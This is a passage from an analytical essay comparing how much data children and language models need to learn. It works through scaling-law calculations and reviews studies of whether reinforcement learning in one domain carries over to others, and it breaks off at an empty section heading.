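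Training environments fall between the two. The model learns by practice, as Sutton would want, and nobody writes its rules. But a person who knows the job may still have to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, which would bring back part of the work of interviewing experts. If every new occupation takes as much of this work as the last, the companies that build environments face the same bottleneck Lenat did, though with far more money to spend on it. Mechanize's plan to have models rebuild existing software avoids much of the problem, because the original program supplies the right answers. Jobs such as calming an angry customer or deciding whom to hire have no original program to copy, so someone still has to define a good result.

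## Language models and children: how much data it takes

People can change careers or learn to drive with modest amounts of practice, but that practice is hard to count in units that also apply to a machine. Language is the best case for comparison because children and language models both learn it from words, and researchers can estimate how many words each receives.

### Two word counts

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years makes 210 million words, and Patel settles on about 200 million tokens. English tokens are slightly shorter than words on average, but the estimate is too rough for that to matter. He estimates that frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he calls the difference close to a millionfold.

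A ratio of one million is the top of his range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's 200 million, and the ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion tokens. AI companies seldom publish how many tokens they used to train their best models, so outsiders can't tell where in this range a particular model falls.

The two totals also yield different amounts of knowledge. A frontier model can discuss tax law, organic chemistry and medieval Japan in dozens of languages, while a person typically learns one or two languages and one occupation from 200 million words. A fairer comparison would count only the text the model needs to match one such person. Nobody knows how much that is, but it must be less than all the text the model was trained on.

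Developers also use more text than they need. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are up to a hundred times "overtrained", meaning that they get far more text than would make the best use of the training budget. A small model trained for very long costs more to train than a larger one that predicts equally well, but is cheaper to run, and companies run their models billions of times. Some of the gap in data between models and children therefore comes from developers' choice to save on running costs.

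### Evolution and the senses

A common objection to this comparison is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years training the brain before the child was born, whereas a language model starts from random weights. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. He puts it at three gigabytes, only 1 to 2 percent of which codes for proteins, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The genome actually fits into about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument, because it has about three billion letters of four kinds and each letter needs only two bits. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for learning, including what the brain treats as success or error, but that the brain's connections still have to form during each person's life.

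He is probably right that nobody inherits anything like a trained network. But a genome has plenty of room for a good learning method, just as the code that trains a large language model takes up very little space. So evolution may well explain why people learn from so little data, but that doesn't make language models any better at it. Nobody adds the decades of research behind the transformer to GPT-3's token count, so it seems fair to leave evolution out of a child's.

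The senses are a more serious problem for Patel's figure. A child also sees, hears, touches and moves, and Patel estimates that all this would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The choice of what to count matters more than any other part of the estimate:

| What counts as a person's data | Person's total | Gap to 10 trillion tokens | Gap to 200 trillion tokens |
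|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 200 million | 50,000 | 1 million |
| All the senses | about 100 billion | 100 | 2,000 |

Patel prefers the first row because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of sensory tokens they miss can't be what makes people intelligent. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens, though he gives no count. The gap may be smaller for a child in a signing family, since signers convey ideas about as fast as speakers do.

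His argument shows that people can do without any one sense, but not that they could do without all of them. A blind child still handles objects and hears where they fall, and a deaf child watches people all day. Testing whether people could do without every sense would require someone who had none, and there is no such person to study.

Children also influence what they learn from. A toddler who points at a strange animal and asks what it is gets the answer when it is most useful, and an adult will often repeat it more simply if the child looks puzzled. In pretraining, a model gets whatever text comes next. A child's tokens may therefore be more useful for learning than a model's, in which case some of the difference in how much data they need comes from the data and not the learner.

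### What a larger model could save

Larger models learn more from the same text. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and Patel guesses that frontier models have about five trillion parameters (weights). If a synapse roughly equals a parameter, models may need less data only after they grow another twentyfold. Researchers can test this with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs.

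Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, and researchers call it the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. A, B and the two exponents come from fitting the formula to training runs, which gave α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because these exponents are small, the penalties shrink slowly. Doubling the data removes only 18 percent of the data penalty, and halving that penalty takes about twelve times as much data.

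The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. On a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1 percent larger must therefore use 1 percent less text. This lowers the size penalty by 0.34 percent and raises the data penalty by 0.28 percent. At the best division of the budget the gain and the loss cancel out, so

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The size penalty is then 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data penalty, and the two together are 1.82 times the data penalty.

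Now suppose the model has unlimited parameters. The size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can rise to 1.82 times its old value before the model predicts any worse than it did. Since the data penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, the developer can cut the data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that bigger models can't close a gap of thousands or millions of times. A model twenty times larger, which he treats as roughly equivalent to a brain, would need about 4.5 times less data.

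The derivation assumes that the developer split the budget optimally between model size and text, and Patel and Han say frontier developers don't. If a model has had a hundred times the optimal amount of text for its size, its data penalty is smaller by a factor of 100^0.28, or 3.6, so its size penalty is now three times its data penalty. Unlimited parameters would remove the size penalty, so the data penalty could be four times larger at the same loss. The model would then need about 4^(1/0.28), or 140, times less text, which would shrink the range of 50,000 to a million to roughly 360 to 7,000. Patel's conclusion still holds, because nobody can build an infinite model and a gap of hundreds of times would remain even if they could. But a factor of ten is too low for heavily overtrained models, which are the ones in his comparison.

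Patel also says that other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. That is true for constants close to these, but if both exponents were 0.1, the same formula would give a saving of a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand. The result therefore depends heavily on exponents that researchers measured on much smaller models.

The law has other limits. *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng's (2026) overview of the field, places it among the laws for the "data-infinite" case, in which the developer never runs out of fresh text, and treats limited data separately. The law's constants were also fitted to one kind of network, one training procedure and one mixture of text. A different way of learning could have a smaller B or a larger β. If β stayed the same, a method that needed only a thousandth of the data would have a B about one-seventh as large. Patel suspects that people are on a different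 scaling curve. If so, the law limits what enlarging today's models can achieve, but not what a new method could.

### Learning from less text

Developers are already looking for such methods, since computing power grows faster than the supply of text. The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that training on the same data up to four times worked almost as well as training on fresh data. The benefit of further passes fell quickly. A model trained on the same sentences too often starts to memorise them, which doesn't help it with new ones.

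*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested how well a model could learn from a fixed collection of text if computing power were unlimited. One method was stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising, typically by pulling the weights towards zero during training. With enough regularisation, larger models kept improving on the same text. Another method, ensembling, was to train several models independently and average their predictions. Models that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them out.

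According to the fitted curves, ensembles reached a lower loss than a single model would at any size. So the limit from the Chinchilla derivation, which assumes a developer can add only parameters, doesn't apply to everything that computing power can achieve. With 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a whole childhood and youth, the best combination of methods needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline. That figure is an estimate of where the curves would end, rather than the score of a trained model. The prediction that the reduction will persist with more text is also an extrapolation.

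A single model an eighth of the ensemble's size, trained to imitate it, kept 83 percent of the benefit. On a collection of mathematical text, the methods used data 17.5 times as efficiently as ordinary further training did. These are large gains for rather simple changes. But even if fivefold gains could be combined without overlapping, closing a 50,000-fold gap would take six or seven of them, and closing a millionfold gap would take more than eight.

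*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* studies another response to the data shortage, in which a model trains on artificial material, such as strings from invented languages, before it trains on real text. This is a little like giving the model an evolutionary past. It uses spare computing power that could otherwise go to repetition or ensembling.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly research competition that began in 2023, makes the comparison with children explicit. In its main tracks, entrants train a model on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words, amounts that *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes as developmentally realistic. A child hearing words at Patel's rate would reach 100 million at about eight and a half. Children usually hear a remark only once, but the rules allow ten passes over the text and unlimited computing power, as *Squeezing More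 from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, so a model can be trained on a billion words in all, counting repeats.

Many of the tests use pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Other tests give the model some extra training on a standard benchmark of language understanding, or compare its predictions with data on how people process language.

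According to the organisers, the winning entries in the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words on the competition's own tests. Arranging the text from simple to difficult, in imitation of childhood, mostly didn't help. Among the 10-million-word entries, the 2025 winner on language tasks learned by filling in hidden words and adjusted which words it hid as training went on. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contest with a limit of 102 million Chinese words. The winning team trained its model to also predict pinyin, the spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters. Both winning methods gave the model more practice per sentence than plain next-word prediction would.

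These results suggest that grammar accounts for little of the gap. Much of a frontier model's training text must teach facts and specialised skills, and some of this is unavoidable, because even a perfect learner can't know the boiling point of bromine without coming across it. That favours the knowledge account. But a good score on sentence pairs doesn't show an eight-year-old's command of language, and models still do poorly in comparisons with people. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), an entry to that year's challenge, neither the new models nor the baselines did well on the tests of human-likeness. The 2026 organisers also added a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026), so future rounds may show whether the methods work beyond English.

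### Better data or better algorithms

If the learning methods used in frontier models have been improving quickly, the gap with people might soon close by itself. Developers need less and less computing power to reach a given level of ability, which could mean that these methods are improving, but the saving can also come from better data. Forecasters usually call this trend algorithmic progress, a name that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, acknowledges is a bit of a misnomer in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

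Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks most algorithmic progress comes from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he writes that few truly algorithmic improvements of recent years had a massive effect. His main exceptions are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and mid-training, a stage in which developers continue pretraining on carefully selected material, and he adds that both depend vitally on their datasets. He also acknowledges smaller gains, such as those from better ways of dividing a network into specialised parts and perhaps from Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights, but he thinks better data has helped far more than most of these.

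Patel and Han tested this idea by taking a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then training small models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 design on 2025 text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing losses would have been unfair to models trained on different text. Improvements in data had cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and improvements in the models had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of gain were largely independent, so new text helped old designs too.

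The largest runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the year's Claude models used fewer than 10^26. The difference could therefore be as large as ten million times, and it probably matters. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful selection helps them more than it would help large ones. They also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible without breakdowns, which an experiment with small runs can't measure.

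*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a group at MIT, uses experiments and extrapolations to attribute most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining to innovations that help more as computing power increases. The many small improvements that help equally at every size together gave less than a tenfold gain. Small models would miss most of the benefit of the innovations that depend on scale. Patel and Han's 12 to 3.7 is therefore good evidence about small models, but it likely overstates data's share at the frontier.

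If Millidge is mostly right, the result partly supports both sides of the larger dispute. The learner itself has improved less than the headline figures imply, as Patel has long suspected. But better data has worked year after year, and users benefit from a more capable model whichever input improved. The data in this experiment improved mainly through larger collections and better filtering, in which developers train one model to pick out useful text for another. Sending experts to record how they do their jobs is a different process, so we can learn little from this experiment about what the next domain will cost.

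It does matter for how long progress can last. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a LessWrong post that introduced Millidge's essay to the forum, predicted that progress would slow as data ran out between 2028 and 2031. Patel and Han are less sure. They didn't test synthetic data (text that models write to train other models), and they regard its usefulness as a crucial open question.

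Patel has another argument for the importance of data. Epoch found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but it can't collect the settings and tricks used to train the model. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those tricks were the main source of progress.

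But copying answers also transfers much of what the tricks achieved. The imitation experiment in *Pre-training under infinite compute* is a small example. The single model got most of the benefit of ensembling by learning from the ensemble's outputs. Someone who saw only its training set might have credited the gain to better data, although a better method had produced that data. The short lag shows that gains spread quickly, but it can't show whether the leading company achieved them through better data or better algorithms.

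### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released rare evidence from inside a frontier company, a plot in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It shows how well the company's base models, which have only been pretrained, predict code that OpenAI kept out of training. The plot measures this in log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss in the Chinchilla law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over every token in the test.

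GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next token. This modest-looking change matters because many tokens in a program are easy to predict, so further gains have to come from the difficult ones.

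Most of the improvement in pretraining loss came late. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 published models for METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February onwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and partly to AI systems that help design their successors. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements almost at once. If so, the faster fall partly reflects a backlog, and it would be a mistake to assume that it will continue at the same rate.

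Some of the shape may also come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* raises the concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for it. Each longer token is harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch to longer tokens could hide progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape is an artefact of the measurement. The post describes this as possible but unlikely.

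The test material is a bigger obstacle to using the series as evidence about learning. If a company adds more code to its training text, its models will predict code better even if they learn no more efficiently than before. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose scores on code would be a poor measure of their general ability because of what they had trained on. No one knows the inherent unpredictability of the test code either, which is E in the Chinchilla law. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable error if E is 0.6, but only a quarter if E is 0.3.

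The series also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) published a similar falling curve for Anthropic two weeks later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and stressed that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's plot, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, though it came out almost three years later and was far more capable in use. Either the change of tokens hid a real improvement in pretraining, or most of the progress in those years came from later training and from reasoning at length before answering.

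Raschka would like to see the plot redrawn with computing power instead of dates. To judge sample efficiency, it would be more useful to know the number of training tokens, along with each model's size and the mix of text it was trained on. If later models of the same size reached a lower loss from the same amount and kind of text, their learning would have improved. OpenAI published the scores without any of these figures.

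## Reinforcement learning: what carries over to untrained domains

OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves don't cover reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Mechanize expects RLVR in thousands of varied environments to make models adaptable, while Sutskever blames the same kind of training for making them narrow. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether the gains carry over by training a model in one field and evaluating it in others.

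### One update, step by step

Suppose a model has to fix a bug in a program. It makes eight separate attempts, which differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. A unit test then scores them: two pass and get 1 point each, and six fail and get 0. The group's mean score is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.43. The training program compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation.

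Each success has an advantage of +1.7 and each failure −0.6. The program adjusts the weights so that every token in the two successes becomes slightly more probable in its context, and every token in the six failures becomes slightly less probable. It also limits how far one update can shift these probabilities, so a single lucky attempt can't make the model much worse.

DeepSeek published this method in 2024 as group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and most of the experiments below used it or a close variant. Because GRPO compares attempts with each other, a rare success counts for more. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been +2.6.

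RLVR gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, even those in a pointless detour, so it takes many tasks to reinforce the useful steps more than the rest. A pass or a fail also provides at most one bit of information for an attempt that may run to 100,000 tokens, whereas pretraining provides a correction after every token. Some of RLVR's poor sample efficiency is therefore inherent in the method. An update can only make the model more likely to repeat what it wrote during its own attempts, so it adds no facts from outside.

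### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

When all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens when all eight pass. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of such a wasted group is

q^8 + (1 − q)^8.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate that a model with a 10 percent success rate wastes 43 percent of its groups because all eight attempts fail. The wasted share rises to 66 percent at a 5 percent success rate and 92 percent at a 1 percent success rate. With 64 attempts per task instead of eight, a model with a 5 percent success rate would waste only about 4 percent of its groups, but each group would take eight times as much compute.

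Another remedy, partial credit, takes fewer resources. Mehta and colleagues scored each attempt by the share of the requested checks it passed, so passing 3 out of 12 earned 0.25 and one failed attempt could rank above another. They gave an attempt zero if it failed any test of the existing program, so that the model couldn't gain points by breaking features that already worked.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, shows how much reinforcement learning depends on the starting point. At first, Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, almost never succeeded in WebShop, a simulated online shop, or in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. Just twenty training steps raised its success rate in WebShop to 34 percent. In SciWorld, its success rate stayed near zero even after extensive practice, and the researchers had to train it on expert demonstrations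 before practice helped.

So RLVR can start in a new domain only after text or demonstrations have brought the model to a modest level there. Because someone has to supply that material, the knowledge account is right on this point.

### Copying solutions or practising

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce demonstrated solutions token by token. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). Models trained with reinforcement learning handled new rules and unfamiliar images better. When the face cards in a card game changed value, for example, models trained on demonstrations tended to keep playing by the old rules.

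Maggie Huan and colleagues similarly found, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other domains better than supervised training on the same problems. A likely reason is that training a model on its own attempts changes its behaviour less than training it to copy solutions from another source, and so is less likely to overwrite other skills.

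These are comparisons between two methods, though. Reinforcement learning can carry over better than copying and still carry over badly.

### From mathematics and code to law and medicine

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, studied 18 open models that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning, most of them on mathematics or code. They compared each model with the one it started from on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, medicine, law, finance and checking facts against tables. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had been trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

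The median model lost about 2.5 points outside its training domain, but individual results varied widely. Eight of the 18 models got worse in their own domain, and six got better outside it. Among the three sizes of one coding model, Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder, the 3-billion-parameter version gained 2.6 points outside its domain, the 7-billion version lost 23.3 and the 14-billion version gained 24.3. Such large differences between versions of the same model suggest that the scores reflect more than skill.

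Answer format may be part of the problem. Fino1-8B, a finance model, fell from 3.3 to 1.3 percent on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. The possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so guessing should score about a third. A model that scores 3 percent probably isn't answering in the format the scoring program requires, so a further drop is weak evidence about its medical knowledge.

Existing models also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions from other subjects. Training on mathematics improved coding, but training on code improved mathematics less reliably, whereas among the 18 existing models each had strongly helped the other. The mathematics and code copies both got worse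 at law, medicine and the other knowledge-heavy tests.

The third copy improved at mathematics and got worse at the kind of question it had practised. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning contains the elements of strict reasoning, but not the other way round. They also argue that the knowledge-heavy subjects have no common pattern of reasoning, so practice in one doesn't help with another. A simpler explanation for some of these results is that a model this small knows little law or medicine, and RLVR can't supply that knowledge.

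Longer training widened the gap between the trained domain and the others. Results also depended on the starting model. After the same mathematics training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in the other domains, whereas the original model had lost 1.8 points in those other domains.

### Sokoban, shops and kitchens

People mostly want AI agents to act over many steps, which question-and-answer tests don't measure. Liu and colleagues trained their 8B model in one interactive environment at a time and tested it in the others. Besides the shop and the laboratory, they used ALFWorld, in which the model does household tasks such as fetching and slicing an apple, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck in a corner.

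After training on Sokoban, a box puzzle, the model succeeded in 13 percent of laboratory tasks. After training on the household simulation, it succeeded in only 10 percent, though one would expect household tasks to be better preparation for laboratory work. Both figures are below the 18 percent it managed before either kind of training. In the version of the experiment that included all four environments, training in any one of them lowered the scores in the other three.

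Liu and colleagues point to two features of the environments. The first is how much information the model must sift through at each step, which they measure by the average length of the description it receives. The second is how much planning the task takes, which they measure by the average number of steps, counting each failure as 50 steps.

| Environment | Characters per description | Average steps |
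|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| SciWorld (laboratory) | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| WebShop (shop) | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld (household) | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Sokoban and the laboratory were high on both counts, and training in them did the least harm elsewhere. Four environments are too few to establish a rule, and the authors call this evidence indicative. They did rule out that Sokoban caused less damage merely because the model learned less from it. After twice as much practice, the model gained about 68 points at Sokoban, more than it gained in the household simulation or the shop, and it still kept its other skills better.

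They also tested the first feature directly by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions in about half of the practice attempts. A kitchen might contain a blue wall, or a monitor showing a page from the online shop. Success in untrained environments was 6 to 43 percent higher than after training without these details, but in most cases this made up only part of the loss. The model may also have learned from the added details to ignore distractions, which is useful but not quite the same as learning from a richer environment.

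Earlier exposure to a domain partly protected the model's performance there when it later practiced in another. In one series of experiments, the researchers first trained the model on examples from the shop, the household and the laboratory, but not from the puzzle Sokoban. Sokoban practice then reduced its success in the shop by 11 percent, compared with 56 percent for a model without this preparation. But after practice in the shop, the prepared model did 36 percent worse at Sokoban, while the unprepared one did about as well as before.

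### Broad and narrow practice

In March 2026, a larger experiment produced much more positive transfer. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 visual puzzles and games and trained a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images. For each of six categories of puzzle, they set aside two kinds of puzzle for testing, trained the model on the rest of the category, and tested it on the reserved puzzles from all six. The table shows how the scores changed, in points out of 100.

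| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

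The score rose in 25 of the 30 cases where the test category differed from the training category. Meng and colleagues conclude that training on varied skills transfers broadly and that narrow training can do harm. Their example of narrow training is geometry, where many tasks require only estimating one number from a picture. A model that has learned to answer immediately from a picture will do badly at tasks that require simulating a process step by step.

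They rank the categories by adding up the gains in each row, which puts Cognition first with 33.1 points and Geometry last with 17.1. But each total includes the category's gain on its own reserved puzzles. Without that gain, Algorithmic leads with 27.8, Cognition drops to fifth and Geometry is still last. So the harm from narrow practice looks fairly solid, but the order of the other categories depends on whether that gain is counted. Geometry was also the smallest category, with eight kinds of puzzle against 23 for Graphs, so it may have offered less practice material.

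Oddly, all six kinds of training in the table improved Cognition and Logic, and Algorithmic training improved Cognition far more than its own category. The model may have learned something that all the puzzles need, such as reading a grid accurately or giving its answer in the required form.

Transfer was less consistent among the multi-turn games, where the model makes one move after another. Training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, raised the model's score in that game from 0.3 to 97.7, and training on the other games raised its FrozenLake score to between 26 and 45. But training on FrozenLake lowered its score in the number game 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5. The model started near zero in most of these games, so its scores had little room to fall, which partly explains why Meng and colleagues saw fewer losses than Liu and colleagues did.

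### From office work to software

Surge AI, which employs Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, sells training data and environments to AI developers. In August 2026, its researchers published what looks like the clearest case of transfer between occupations, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-122B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research. None was a software-engineering task, yet the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 realistic changes to existing software, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent.

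The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed. Its net gain was about 42, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. That difference is too large to be luck on individual tasks, but we can't tell from a single training run whether a second would do as well.

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the gain to better working habits. The original model ran a formal test in 37.5 percent of its coding attempts, and the trained one in 73.3 percent. The trained model also added about a quarter as many lines of code and spent less effort rereading what it had already seen. The researchers found similar differences outside coding. In one data-analysis task, the models had to calculate what share of homepage clicks led to a store visit. The trained model divided correctly, while the original divided the wrong way round, got rates above 100 percent, noted that this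 was strange and carried on.

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, report gains of 2.8 to 9.6 points from the same training run on four other outside benchmarks. Even with four attempts per task, the original model had fully solved only 17 percent of the office tasks, too few for reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards. They therefore first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. Some of the improvement may come from this imitation rather than from reinforcement learning.

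The office tasks also included command-line work, which overlaps with programming. The reward gave low-scoring attempts some credit for effort, such as calling several tools, which could have made the model more persistent. No one trained a second copy of the model on a similar amount of coding data, so we can't say how well office tasks substitute for coding tasks.

An earlier experiment from Surge used a simulated customer-support department. In *Corecraft*, Mehta (2026) reports that a model trained there improved by 11.4 points on new tasks of the same kind and by 7.4 points on an outside test of retail customer service, a closely related task. Mehta partly credits the simulation's realism. Liu and colleagues found that realism wasn't a major factor, and training on their abstract box puzzle did less damage than training on a realistic household. The two findings are compatible if realism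 matters mainly when the new job closely resembles the practice.

Training on tasks that each span several environments also seems to help. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports that this training improved or maintained the scores of Qwen3 models of three sizes on four outside benchmarks. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a planning test rose from 1.7 to 10.8.

### A trillion parameters and 1,700 coding tasks

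In October 2026, Mehta and colleagues tried the method on a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters. They trained it on 1,700 expert-written tasks, going through each once, without first training it to copy solutions. In 1,000 of the tasks, the model had to change an existing program, and in the other 700 it had to produce a result by typing commands. It never saw the tests used to score its program changes. After training, it did better on all six outside benchmarks.

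| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

Surge collected its tasks before four of these benchmarks came out, so those four are unlikely to have leaked into the training material. Two of the benchmarks also used an unfamiliar harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. The model still gained 14.6 and 20 points on them, which suggests it had learned more than the quirks of its training software. SWE-Marathon requires building complete systems, which can take a human expert up to 400 hours, far longer than any task in the training.

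Together, the gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. The SWE-Marathon result is weak evidence on its own, because five of 20 tasks were solved instead of one, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 42. Terminal-Bench 4 is a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3, so the six benchmarks count as five separate tests.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that "a way of finishing work" transferred, rather than domain knowledge, which the model largely had already. The original model's failures on DeepSWE support this. Half of its failed attempts passed at least 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model placed both functions as instructed.

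In another task, the model had to write a program that decompresses files, with no existing tool to check it against. The trained model first wrote a compressor, so that it could compress some data, decompress it and check whether the result matched the original. The training set had no such tasks, but every training task had left the model to find its own evidence that its work was correct.

Surge has an interest in showing that small collections of expert tasks work well. The researchers also chose their detailed examples from tasks that the trained model had newly solved, which makes its habits look good. All six benchmarks test coding or other command-line work. Transfer from repairing software to building whole systems is valuable, but it is within one broad domain, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model also improved in a different one, such as contract law.

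### New abilities or better reliability

A higher score on the first attempt can mean that a model has learned to do something new, or that it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by letting models make many attempts at each problem. The models trained with RLVR did better when only one attempt counted, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often solved more of the problems. Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already produce.

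Testing a model with one attempt per problem can be misleading. If a model solves a problem once in fifty tries, a single try will nearly always fail, but 200 tries will have a 98 percent chance of including a success. If training then raises its success rate to one in two, single-try tests will make this look like a new ability, even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally.

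Surge's results fit this interpretation. The original model mostly knew what to do but narrowly failed, as one would expect if reliability was the problem. The rise from none to five of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 doesn't refute it, because the researchers gave each model only one attempt per task, and the original model might have solved some of those five with more attempts. Running it a hundred times on those five tasks would be a fair test.

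But the distinction matters less as tasks get longer. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish about 8 percent of such jobs. At 99 percent per step, it will finish about 60 percent. The second model can't do any single step that the first couldn't, but an employer would reasonably say that only the second can do the job.

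Yue and colleagues' finding gives more reason to doubt that practice can replace knowledge. If RLVR mainly brings out what a model already has, it will do little in a domain that pretraining barely covered.

### Why the studies disagree

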